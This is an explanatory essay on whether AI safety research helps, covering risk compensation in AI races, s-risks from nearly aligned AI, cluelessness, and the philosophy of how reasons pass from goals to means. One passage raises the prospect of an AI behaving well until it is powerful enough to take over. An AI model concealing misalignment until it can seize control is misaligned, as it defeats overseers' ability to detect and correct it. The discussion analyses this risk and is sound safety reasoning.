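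They answer the claim about learning by saying that an argument that is right about one climb is right about every climb. The last column of the table shows why this fails if development continues, because safer AI has fewer accidents. They consider AI's benefits too speculative to outweigh the final disaster. Their answer about preventable disasters is better. Nobody can be sure that the largest disaster is unavoidable, and AI that seems safe may attract more investment and bring that disaster sooner.

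The second premise would be more plausible if early accidents led governments to ban dangerous AI research. Cappelen and Hawthorne make this argument in separate work with Simon Goldstein. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find it intuitively appealing but doubt that it is permissible to allow serious accidents for the sake of a ban that may never come. An accident also has to be bad enough to alarm people but not too bad to recover from, and companies could call a small one a fixable fault. There might be no warning if AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also struggle to use it convincingly as an argument for safety.

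OpenAI released a new model after its September 2026 pause, which gives the premise little support. But the incident that led to the pause was far smaller than the accidents Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, and a disaster that killed thousands of people might have a much larger effect.

One reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether the argument by Cappelen and colleagues assumes its conclusion. This is partly fair, since the argument rests mostly on the second premise. Another pointed out that the main measure the best-known advocates of AI safety want is a halt to development. A halt doesn't help AI become more powerful before it fails, so the third premise is false for that measure. A third reader accepted that the argument applied to his own alignment methods, but noted that people seemed to be rushing ahead even without promising methods, in which case withholding safety work would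 not keep AI weak.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

People sometimes take more risks when a risky choice becomes safer, a response known as risk compensation. Suppose a company can release a powerful AI system with a 12% chance of causing a disaster or a weaker one with a 2% chance. The company won't accept a risk above 10%, so it releases the weaker system. A new safety method then cuts the powerful system's risk to 8%, so the company releases that one instead, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 8%.

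If the company had been willing to release the powerful system at a 12% risk, the same method would have cut the risk by four percentage points. It raises the risk by six points if the company would otherwise have waited, so it is worth developing only if the chance that the company would have gone ahead anyway exceeds 6/(4 + 6), or 0.6. A much better method that cut the risk to 1% would help in both cases.

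*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses risk compensation in a model of two states racing to use a new technology, such as AI weapons. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and, in each period, some chance of moving up a level. A state can use the most capable version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster. A state with the highest level of knowledge can win without risk.

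Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, with *e* between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call *e* "enmity" because it measures how much a state minds its rival's victory. Since *e* is less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, but each may still risk a disaster to avoid losing.

In one of their examples, *e* is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the risk from using the most capable version is below about 17%, both states use it at once. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and if its rival catches up, both use only the weaker version.

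Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make both states less cautious. With the example's other inputs, the overall chance of disaster would rise from about 4% to about 17%. Further research would lower it again, but only to slightly above 5%, because in the example the most capable version can't become safer than the weaker one. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available.

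According to the published abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when competitors are not using the riskiest technologies. If competitors already use those technologies, making them safer reduces the danger. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using them, so safety research is less likely to backfire in their case. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small improvements until they can make the technology much safer, or work on making a weaker version of it safe. They also find that reducing enmity never raises the risk of disaster.

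An experiment gives some reason to doubt that people respond so precisely to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

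The findings about opponents and falling behind come from exploratory analyses, and the players weren't running AI companies. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. But if developers behave similarly, a modest improvement in safety may change their decisions less than the model predicts. A method that makes one company willing to release a dangerous system could still do wider harm, because its rivals may follow.

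### Near misses and suffering

For people who care most about preventing suffering, an almost aligned AI could be worse than a completely misaligned one. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, asked how safety researchers weigh this possibility. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone and then have no use for minds. An AI with values close to ours would value minds and might create vast numbers of them, so a small error in its goals could produce enormous suffering. For example, a sign error could turn the aim of minimising suffering into maximising it.

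A safety researcher who posts as steve2152 replied by comparing the problem to throwing darts. The bullseye is a very good future, some other parts of the board are terrible, and missing the board scores zero. If most throws would otherwise miss the board, slightly better aim could do harm by landing some of them on the terrible parts. But he thinks they will land on the board anyway, because everybody wants AI to do roughly what they intend and will try the obvious techniques. Better aim then brings the throws closer to the bullseye. He limited this claim to the kind of AI he considers most likely.

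MichaelStJules wasn't convinced that better aim would help even then. An AI closer to human values might create more minds, and other AI systems might threaten those minds to influence it. Steve2152 agreed that an AI with the full range of human values would bring some dangers that other kinds wouldn't. But safety research also includes asking whether to build such an AI, and researchers might recommend building one with narrower goals.

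The break-even formula shows where they disagree. Suppose a miss means human extinction and is worth zero, and safety work turns some misses into either bullseyes or near misses. If a bullseye is worth 100 and a near miss −100, the work is worthwhile if more than half of those throws become bullseyes. If a near miss is ten times as bad as a bullseye is good, more than about 91% must become bullseyes. Anyone who counts extinction as a loss will accept a lower share.

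If AIs would come close to human values even without safety work, every near miss that the work turns into a success is a gain, and there is no break-even share of successes to reach. Steve2152 argues plausibly that this is the case, but his argument depends on a prediction about how future AI will work. Some projects reduce the danger whether or not he is right, such as checking for sign errors before anyone trains an AI on a description of what people value.

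### When nobody knows whether the work helps

All these calculations compare a probability with the break-even point, but sometimes the evidence is too weak to show even which side of that point the probability is on. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls one version of this problem complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. For example, an alignment method could prevent a takeover by AI but could also help a dictator. In simple cluelessness, an act could also have enormous unforeseen effects, but there is no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, so they cancel.

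One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the probability *p* of limits on AI's operators could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the expected benefit of obedience, 75*p* − 20, ranges from −12.5 to 25. What to do then depends on the decision rule.

- Someone who uses the middle of the range, 0.35, will secure obedience, for an expected gain of 6.25.
- Someone who compares the worst cases will not, because the expected value can be as low as 28 with obedience but only as low as 40.5 without it.
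- The maximality rule rejects an option only if some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so it permits either choice.

In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen applied the maximality rule to charity. He argued that we are so uncertain about the distant future that the rule doesn't require a donor to prefer malaria nets to granting the wishes of sick children. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the rule, but the other rules have problems too. Using the middle of a range means relying on a precise number that the evidence doesn't support, and comparing worst cases can let one remote possibility determine the choice.

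Some consequences never get a probability because nobody has thought of them. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of essays that this *unawareness* leaves people who want to do the most good overall unable to say whether an act is better or worse than its alternatives. Limits on operators seemed safe to support because they add at least 5 in the table. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that unforeseen consequences will replace the ones in the table, and that their average effect could be anything from −100 to 100. The foreseen benefit is then at least 4.5, but the unforeseen consequences could add or subtract up to 10.

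The usual reply is that unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they can be ignored. Critics answer that ignorance is no reason to think the good and bad effects balance exactly. This seems right, but ignorance is also no reason to choose a range as wide as −100 to 100, and with a range of −40 to 40 the limits would still be worth having.

MichaelStJules and steve2152 eventually came to the same issue in their dispute. MichaelStJules said that learning about s-risks had made him more clueless about nearly every intervention. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who had found that AI projects he investigated were nearly as likely to do harm as good. Muehlhauser therefore mostly funded work to build knowledge and train people. Steve2152 suspected that Muehlhauser's finding applied more to governance than to technical research.

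He also compared safety research to studying the rules before a game. A team that plans for an hour will probably beat one that watches television, even though neither can test its ideas beforehand. The comparison leaves out the possibility that research helps reckless developers as well as careful ones. His better example is a firefighter, who doesn't stop to wonder whether wetting a burning wall might have some unknown bad effect. Steve2152 concluded that one should drop a project with a clear benefit only if a hard search turns up a comparably clear and specific harm. That standard would still count against some projects, since misuse and risk compensation are specific harms with known mechanisms.

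He recommended changing a project to remove its likely harms, while MichaelStJules was looking for combinations of projects that offset one another's risks. The example of obedience and limits shows how a combination can help. If the chance of limits lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6, a funder can't tell whether obedience alone would do good or harm. Suppose the funder also pays for a campaign that raises this chance by 0.3, wherever in the range it starts. Funding both projects gives an expected value of 52 at the lower end of the range and 92 at the upper end, compared with 40.5 and 43 for funding neither. On the foreseen consequences, the two projects together do good at every probability in the range.

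## Does a reason for a goal give a reason for what the goal requires?

People often defend safety work without calculating anything, by arguing that a good future matters enormously and requires aligned AI, so aligning AI must matter enormously too. Philosophers who study practical reason have examined the general form of this inference. They use the term *transmission* for the passing of a reason from a goal to what the goal requires, and they disagree about when it happens and how much of the reason's weight passes.

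A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and other reasons can outweigh it. What someone *ought* to do depends on all their reasons together, so a person can have a reason to do something they ought not to do.

### Two principles of transmission

The narrower principle is about necessary means:

> *If you ought to do something, and some other act is a necessary means to it, then you ought to do that other act.*

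Kant wrote that a rational person who wills an end also wills the necessary means in their power. Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, interprets this as a similar principle about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes two versions. On the weak version, a reason for a goal gives some reason for each necessary means, while on the strong version, the reason for each means is as strong as the reason for the goal.

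Benjamin Kiesewetter has defended both the principle about "ought" and the strong version for reasons. White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that Kiesewetter's defence relies on two principles that we should accept only with qualifications. One is that if you ought to do each of two things, you can do both.

Many goals have no single necessary means. Someone who has to be in Oxford by noon can take the train or the coach, and seems to have a reason to take either, though neither is necessary. The philosopher Joseph Raz therefore proposed a wider principle. If you have a reason to do something, and no other reason defeats it, you have a reason to carry out any one of the plans that would facilitate it, but only one. Kiesewetter and Gertken, in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, discuss a similar principle called Liberal Transmission:

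> *If you have a final reason to do something, you have a reason to take any means to it.*

A final reason is a reason to do something for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. You have a final reason to avoid toothache, for example, but only an instrumental reason to visit the dentist.

### Necessary conditions that are not means

In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a traveller helps a man whom robbers have beaten. The traveller ought to help the beaten man, which he can do only if someone has beaten him. If everything an obligatory act requires were also obligatory, the robbers ought to have beaten the man. Logicians call this the Good Samaritan paradox, and it arises in any system of logic in which whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.

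Stegenga discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Alf Ross. If you ought to post a letter, the same rule implies that you ought to post it or burn it, because posting it makes "you post it or burn it" true.

Both puzzles rely on treating a logical consequence of an act as a step towards that act. The principles above apply only to means, which an agent can bring about and which help to produce the goal. The robbery has already happened, so the traveller can't bring it about.

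This doesn't quite settle the matter, because on a day when nobody is hurt, the traveller could attack somebody and then bandage the wounds. The attack would be a necessary step towards helping a victim. But the traveller's reason to help comes from the injury, so before anyone is hurt he has no reason to help that could give him a reason to attack. He does always have a reason to make sure that nobody lies injured without help, but attacking people doesn't serve that goal.

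The conditions in the standard example differ in the same way. A safety programme can make the difference only if it is needed, but this gives nobody a reason to build dangerous AI, because the need is what gives people a reason to run the programme. The problem must also have a solution, which researchers can look for but can't make exist. People can bring about adoption, and it helps to prevent the catastrophe. Adoption is therefore the only necessary means among the three conditions, so a reason to prevent the catastrophe can be a reason to bring about adoption but not the other two.

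### Monstrous means

Liberal Transmission seems to produce too many reasons. In an example from Kiesewetter and Gertken, the president of a powerful country has a mild headache. He could cure it by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of other people. Since launching the missile is a means to ending the pain, Liberal Transmission implies that he has a reason to do it.

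The philosopher Mark Schroeder answers objections of this kind by saying that the reason exists but is odd to mention. People who say there is a reason to do something usually imply that the reason has significant weight, and this one has almost none by comparison. Kiesewetter and Gertken don't find this explanation convincing. The reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings from destruction massively outweigh the reason to save one other painting, yet it doesn't sound odd to say there is a reason to save the one. Kiesewetter and Gertken also find it hard to believe that the headache gives the president any reason to launch, even if everybody agrees beforehand that "reason" may refer to something very weak.

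Kiesewetter and Gertken suggest that a final reason for a goal gives a reason to take some means to it, but not a separate reason for each particular means. Suppose you can rescue someone from an island by boat or by an exhausting swim. Supporters of Liberal Transmission say that there is more reason to swim than to do nothing, which seems to require a reason to swim. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that swimming can be the better choice without one. Touching your own nose is better than killing an innocent person, even if you have no reason to touch your nose. Similarly, the reason to take some means to the rescue counts against doing nothing, and it outweighs the effort of the swim.

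Both sides agree that the president shouldn't launch the missile, so the dispute makes little difference to what anyone should do. It matters more as a warning about arguments for AI safety work. The reason to prevent an AI catastrophe is a reason to take some effective means of preventing it, but not necessarily a reason to support every project that might help.

The drawbacks of a necessary means also count against the goal. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a college can improve its policy only if somebody kills an old don who blocks every change. The principle about "ought" doesn't imply that anyone ought to kill him, because if the improvement requires a murder, it isn't true that anyone ought to bring it about.

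Chains of means cause a further problem, which the philosopher Matthew Bedke calls *subversion*. You have a reason to make your friend happy, and buying him a present is a means to that. Stealing his money is a means to buying the present, and killing him is a means to stealing his money. If at each step a reason for the goal gives you a reason for the means, your reason to make him happy gives you a reason to kill him.

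The solution is to let only final reasons pass to means, as Liberal Transmission does. Killing your friend isn't a means to making him happy, so a reason to make him happy gives you no reason to kill him. The same restriction resolves another example in the encyclopedia, in which Kenny needs to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would complete the intermediate step of baking a loaf, but it would defeat the goal by using up all the flour.

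Safety work can involve chains like this. Preventing a catastrophe may require research on very capable AI systems, and the research requires somebody to build them. Whether there is a reason to build such a system depends on whether building it would make a catastrophe less likely overall, not just on whether it would help the research.

### Reasons to be consistent

So far the goal has been something a person has good reason to pursue. People also pursue goals for no good reason, and it would be strange if that gave them reasons to take the means. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) points out that, if it did, someone who decided to fill their stomach with any old liquid would have a reason to drink a glass of petrol. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem.

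Rippon and others solve it by applying the reason to a combination of attitudes and acts. On their view, you have a reason to make it true that *if you intend the goal, you take the necessary means*. This is called a wide-scope principle because "reason" governs the whole conditional. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* describes the approach as a requirement either to intend the means or not to intend the end. The petrol drinker can satisfy this requirement by giving up the plan.

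The intention alone can't give someone a reason to drink petrol, because one can't separate the second half of the conditional from the first. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But even if the cat is on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is *necessarily* on the mat.

Raz objected that there is still a reason to drink petrol, because drinking it is one of two ways to satisfy the principle. He held that a reason to do one thing or another is a reason to do each. Rippon rejects that step, which rests on the same reasoning as Raz's principle about plans. By that reasoning, a reason to tell a joke would also be a reason to tell a racist joke. If Kiesewetter and Gertken are right to reject Liberal Transmission, Raz's objection also loses its support.

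Under the wide-scope principle, a government is inconsistent if it intends to prevent an AI catastrophe but refuses to take any of the steps it believes are necessary. But it could become consistent by abandoning the goal, so the principle doesn't show that it should pay for safety work. The case for paying depends on whether the goal is worth pursuing and how much of its importance the work shares.

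### Required steps that achieve nothing

Suppose a safe with $1,000 inside opens only with two keys, and one of them is at the bottom of the sea. Finding the other key is necessary for opening the safe, but nobody should spend an afternoon looking for it. The strong version of transmission says that there is as much reason to find the key as to get the money, which can't be right. (If the goal will fail because of the agent's own later choices, as when Professor Procrastinate accepts a book review that he will never write, philosophers disagree about whether to take that failure as given.)

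A step may also be pointless because the goal will be achieved without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who is certain to give a patient a drug that relieves the pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. The second drug would help to cause the relief, but the doctor has no reason to give it, because any drawback, however small, would make giving it a mistake. If there were a small reason to give it, a small enough drawback would not outweigh that reason.

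A necessary means can't be superfluous in this way, since the goal would fail without it. But trying to secure it can be superfluous if somebody else is certain to do so anyway.

### Raising the probability of the goal

Stegenga develops the idea, which he credits to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, that a reason for a goal gives a reason for a means only if the means makes the goal more probable. This explains why there is no reason to look for the useless key or give the second drug. It also fits ordinary cases, such as Elson's (2019) example of Rhys, who wants to win a bike in a raffle and so has reason to buy more tickets. Some philosophers conclude that promoting an outcome is the same thing as raising its probability.

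Under Kolodny's own condition, which differs a little from Stegenga's, a reason for a goal passes to an act if there is some chance that the act will help bring about the goal. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, argues that this gives the wrong weights. He imagines that a rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead, and that an interceptor already in the air has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. You can fire a second interceptor, which has a 0.5 chance of hitting the warhead if the first misses. Or you can send out an electromagnetic pulse, which has a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor arrives. You can't do both.

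| Option | Chance of stopping the warhead | Rise over doing nothing | Chance that the option helps to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Second interceptor | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pulse | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The pulse is more likely to be what stops the warhead, but half the times it does, the first interceptor would have hit anyway. The second interceptor saves more lives on average, so there is more reason to fire it. Bedke allows that Kolodny may use "helps to bring about" broadly enough to agree. For safety research, the last column of the table corresponds to the chance that a team's method is the one that prevents a catastrophe, and the column before it to the team's chance of making the difference.

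Stegenga uses a ratio to measure how much reason passes from a goal to a means. The ratio is the probability that someone took the means given that they reached the goal, divided by the probability that they took the means given that they didn't reach the goal. If 80% of people who lose weight have been exercising, and 60% of people who don't lose weight have, the ratio is about 1.3. Reason passes to the means if the ratio is above 1, and more passes when the ratio is higher.

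This tests whether an act is evidence for the goal, but it doesn't measure how much reason there is to do the act. Stegenga compares Deb, who studies every night, with Sara, who almost never does. Suppose that studying would raise either student's chance of doing well on an exam from 0.2 to 0.9. If Deb studies with probability 0.99 and Sara with probability 0.1, the ratio is about 1.08 for Deb and 24 for Sara. Stegenga counts this kind of difference as a merit, because advising Deb to study would be pointless. But Deb loses as much as Sara if she doesn't study. It is her tutor who has little reason to remind her, because the reminder would change nothing.

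The ratio also exaggerates small chances. An act that raises the probability of a goal from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of about 100. An act that raises it from 0.5 to 0.75 has a ratio of 3, though it reaches the goal far more often.

Stegenga also counts it as an advantage that the ratio gives a person no reason to kill themselves to avoid hunger, even though doing so would make hunger less likely. But if one uses the same probabilities throughout, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the act raises the probability of the goal. So the ratio can't rule out monstrous means, which have to count as bad because of their other effects or because they break a moral rule.

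### How much weight passes

Expected value gives a simpler measure. Let *V* be the value of reaching the goal rather than missing it. Let *p*₁ be the chance of reaching it if you take the step, and *p*₀ the chance if you don't. The step also has other effects, with a total value of *E*₁ if you take it and *E*₀ if you don't. The two expected values are then *p*₁*V* + *E*₁ and *p*₀*V* + *E*₀, so the difference that the step makes is

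(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* + (*E*₁ − *E*₀)

The first term is the weight the step gets from the goal, which is how much the step raises the goal's probability times the goal's value. The second term includes the step's cost, any harm it does and any good it does apart from the goal. The nuclear missile has a high first term but an extremely negative second term.

If the step is necessary and would not otherwise happen, *p*₀ is zero, and the weight passed on is *p*₁ × *V*, the chance of reaching the goal once the step is taken times the value of the goal. If there is a chance *q* that somebody else would take the step just as well, *p*₀ is *q* × *p*₁, and the weight is (1 − *q*) × *p*₁ × *V*.

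| Necessary step | Chance of the goal once the step is taken | Chance that the step would happen anyway | Weight passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only thing missing | 1 | 0 | *V* |
| One of several things missing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4*V* |
| The same, but others may take the step | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.12*V* |
| Useless, because the goal will fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain to happen anyway | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The strong principle, that the full weight of a reason passes to a necessary means, is correct only in the first row. It sounds plausible perhaps because the step is the only thing missing in most everyday examples, such as flipping a switch to light a room.

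Philosophers have proposed other measures. Evers (2011), in *Weight for Stephen Finlay*, considers a theory of the weight of reasons based on expected utility, then suggests a simpler one. Bedke also multiplies the importance of the end by a rise in its probability, but he measures the rise from the worst option available. He objects to comparing each act with what would otherwise happen, using his own attempts to finish a paper as an example. He will go to the coffee shop, but would otherwise go to the cinema, so going to the coffee shop is compared with going to the cinema. Staying at home is instead compared with going to the coffee shop, because that is what he would do if he decided against staying at home.

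| Place | Chance of finishing the paper | Rise over what would otherwise happen | Rise over the worst option | Rise over the coffee shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coffee shop | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Park | 0.50 | Depends on the alternative | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Cinema | 0.25 | Depends on the alternative | 0 | −0.50 |

If we compare each place with what would otherwise happen, he has a strong reason to go to the coffee shop and none to stay at home, though the two are equally good. Bedke is right that this can't be correct, but the error comes from using a different baseline for each option. The last two columns each use one baseline for every option, and both give the same order and the same gaps between options, as any fixed baseline would.

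For a funder, the most convenient baseline is what happens if they do nothing. Suppose a funder could sabotage other people's safety work, reducing the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.900 to 0.800. If the funder measures from this worst option, the programme in the standard example has a weight of 0.105*V*, and doing nothing has a weight of 0.1*V*. The programme is still only 0.005*V* better than doing nothing, and the funder should compare its cost with that difference. A funder who used 0.105*V* instead would overpay by a factor of up to 21.

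### Causes and signs

The probabilities in the formula have to be *causal*, meaning they measure what the step would bring about. They can be very different from *evidential* probabilities, which measure how likely the goal is once one learns that somebody has taken the step.

Kolodny gives the example of a boxer who always grits his teeth before he throws a punch. He is much more likely to land a punch just after gritting his teeth than at other times. But gritting his teeth doesn't help him, and if anything it warns his opponent. Bedke therefore requires that the act itself be at least part of what makes the goal more probable.

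Suppose that half of AI companies are careful and half are careless, and that 80% of careful companies publish a safety plan but only 20% of careless ones do. A careful company has a 0.9 chance of avoiding a serious accident and a careless one has a 0.5 chance, whether or not it publishes a plan. If a company has published a plan, it is careful with probability 0.8, so its chance of avoiding an accident is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If it hasn't, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. With evidential probabilities, the formula therefore gives publishing a plan 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24 of the value of avoiding an accident, even though a law that made every company publish one would prevent no accidents. Plans do help identify which companies are careful, which may be worth something, but that is a different benefit from preventing accidents.

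Not everyone accepts that causal probabilities are the right ones for every decision. In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the money is there but doesn't cause it to be there. Bedke therefore suggests that taking one box may not be the best means to the most money, but evidential decision theorists would take one box. Someone who takes one box can still agree that a compulsory safety plan is useless, since they know the company published it because the law required it, not because the company is careful.

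Average effects can also mislead. Stegenga borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Birth-control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. The pill might therefore reduce clots among women as a whole, but it would only increase the risk for Anne, a nun who won't become pregnant. Stegenga considers requiring that a means raise the probability of the goal in every background situation, or at least never lower it.

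Either rule would solve Anne's problem but would exclude too much. Both would exclude a treatment that cures 99 patients in 100 and harms the other one, yet a doctor who can't tell which patient it will harm has good reason to use it. A better rule is to use the probabilities for one's actual situation or, if that is unknown, to weight each possible situation by its probability. Anne knows that she won't become pregnant, so the pill has no benefit for her.

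### Is alignment worth as much as a good future?

The argument that began with a good future can now be stated in full:

1. A good future is worth *V* more than the future we would have without it.
2. A good future requires alignment.
3. So alignment is worth *V*.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. For example, both keys to the safe are necessary for getting the $1,000, but if each were worth $1,000, it would make sense to pay up to $2,000 for the pair. A key is worth $1,000 only to someone who already has the other one. To someone with a 0.5 chance of finding the other key, it is worth $500.

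A good future probably depends on more than two conditions. Suppose it requires alignment, a government that doesn't abuse powerful AI and the avoidance of other disasters, and that the last two hold together with probability 0.4 if alignment succeeds. If alignment would otherwise certainly fail, guaranteeing it is worth 0.4*V*, where *V* is the value of a good future. If researchers would solve it anyway with probability 0.7, guaranteeing it is worth 0.12*V*. No single project guarantees alignment, and one that raises its probability by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.4 × *V*, or 0.004*V*.

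The conclusion would be nearly true if a good future were almost certain once alignment succeeded, and if alignment would otherwise almost certainly fail. Some people believe both. They expect an aligned superintelligence to deal with the remaining dangers and think current research is hopeless. But both are claims about probabilities, and the importance of a good future is not evidence for either.

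The second premise may also be false as stated. Carlsmith points out that humanity could reach a good future without alignment by never building superintelligence. If the chance of a good future is 0.4 with alignment and 0.1 without it, securing alignment when it would otherwise fail is worth 0.3*V*. A more accurate premise is that a good future requires alignment *if somebody builds superintelligence*.

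The gap between 0.4 and 0.1 could overstate the effect of alignment. A competent and cooperative world is more likely both to solve alignment and to govern AI well afterwards, so aligned worlds would turn out better than unaligned ones even if alignment itself contributed little. The weight that alignment inherits from the goal depends only on the part of the gap that alignment causes.

The expected value also has to include the work's other effects. In the earlier example of obedience and limits, an AI that obeyed its operator made the future worse if nothing limited the operator's power. An alignment method with that effect can have a negative total value even though a good future requires it. Other effects can be positive. For example, research that makes today's systems more reliable has some value even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

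## Does the reason survive if the other requirements will not be met?

A necessary step may be pointless if nobody is going to take the other steps. Whether there is still a reason to take it depends partly on who would fail to take the others. Someone who expects to give up halfway through a project could still decide to finish it, but they can't make that decision for other people.

### Professor Procrastinate

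Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, discuss a professor who has to decide whether to review a book. Professor Procrastinate is the best person for the job and could write the review if he accepted. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and no review will ever appear. If he declines, somebody less qualified will write one. With made-up values, his options are:

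| What the professor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 6 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | 0 |

*Actualists* hold that what you ought to do now can depend on what you would do later. Accepting would lead to a value of 0 and declining to a value of 6, so they say he ought to decline. *Possibilists* hold that only what you *could* do later matters. The best thing he can do is accept and write, so they say he ought to accept.

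The formula for how much weight a goal gives a step uses the chance of reaching the goal once someone has taken the step. Actualists and possibilists disagree about what value to use when that chance depends on the agent's own later choices. If Procrastinate bases it on a forecast of what he will do, he should accept only if he is more than 60% likely to write the review, since 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists who deny that Procrastinate ought to accept, but they also say that he ought to accept *and* write. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains that they separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare. Declining is better than accepting when those are the only two options, but accepting and writing is best when the options are complete plans.

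Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism against the objection that he can't both decline and write the review. Their answer, which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, is that he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, so it would no longer be true that he ought to decline.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) collects objections to both views. Possibilism implies that Procrastinate ought to accept, no matter how terrible the results would be if he never wrote the review. Yet a friend who knows him well would surely tell him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman replies that the best advice isn't always true. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and lives depend on the child turning right, you should say "turn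 left".

Christopher Woodard objects that possibilism is just as hard to believe when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith would benefit from a trip, but she is afraid of flying and won't board the plane even if she buys a ticket. It seems odd to say that she should buy one anyway. Possibilists can answer that Smith ought to buy the ticket and fly, but that if she won't fly, she ought not to buy it.

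The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer could choose never to kill anyone, but if he kills nobody today, he will choose to kill ten people tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

*Securitism* is a compromise. It considers only the options an agent can secure by what they intend now. Procrastinate should therefore accept if a firm decision today would get the review written, and decline if he would fail to write it whatever he decided today. This seems right about Procrastinate, because a review he can't secure now is of little use to the editor. But it doesn't help with the murderer if no decision he makes today would stop him tomorrow. According to the encyclopedia, a central idea behind securitism is that we should take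 the parts of our own future that we can't secure as given, just as we do with other people's futures.

### The dispute between Kiesewetter and White

Kiesewetter (2015), in *Instrumental Normativity*, defends the principle that you ought to take the necessary means to whatever you ought to do, and rejects actualism. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, you ought to see your doctor, which requires a day off work. You could go, but if you take the day off, you will in fact sit at home worrying. Actualists say that you ought to see the doctor and that you ought to go to work, although you can't do both.

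Kiesewetter argues that this can't be right about the "ought" people use to decide what to do. It is irrational to believe you ought to do something and not intend to do it, and it is also irrational to intend two things you know you can't do together. So anyone who believed both of the actualist's claims, and knew that they conflict, would have to be irrational. He thinks believing the truth about what you ought to do can't force you to be irrational, so the two claims can't both be true.

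He still has to explain why going to work seems more sensible than wasting a day at home. He says you ought to make sure that *if you won't see your doctor, you don't take the day off*. You can comply with this either by seeing the doctor or by going to work. It doesn't follow that you ought to go to work, for the same reason that a wide-scope principle doesn't give anyone a reason to drink petrol.

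White objects that the explanation proves too much. The same reasoning implies that you ought to make sure that, if you won't see your doctor, you wear a tinfoil hat, since seeing the doctor satisfies that conditional too. But someone who doesn't see the doctor gets nothing right by wearing the hat, so a conditional of this kind doesn't explain what is good about going to work.

White also thinks Kiesewetter misidentifies the source of the irrationality. You ought to go to work only because you are failing to do what you know you should, so your belief that you ought to go to work is a response to your irrationality, not its cause. If you decided to see the doctor, you would no longer be obliged to go to work. White therefore accepts that two obligations can conflict when one applies only because you won't fulfil the other.

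Another of his examples is a country doctor with two patients in labour, too far apart for her to help both. The first patient needs her more, but the doctor is tired and has decided to go to bed. On Kiesewetter's original account, her reason to help the first patient is an equally strong reason not to help the second, so she has decisive reason not to help the second. But she can hardly use the first patient's need to justify staying in bed, because she isn't going to help that patient either.

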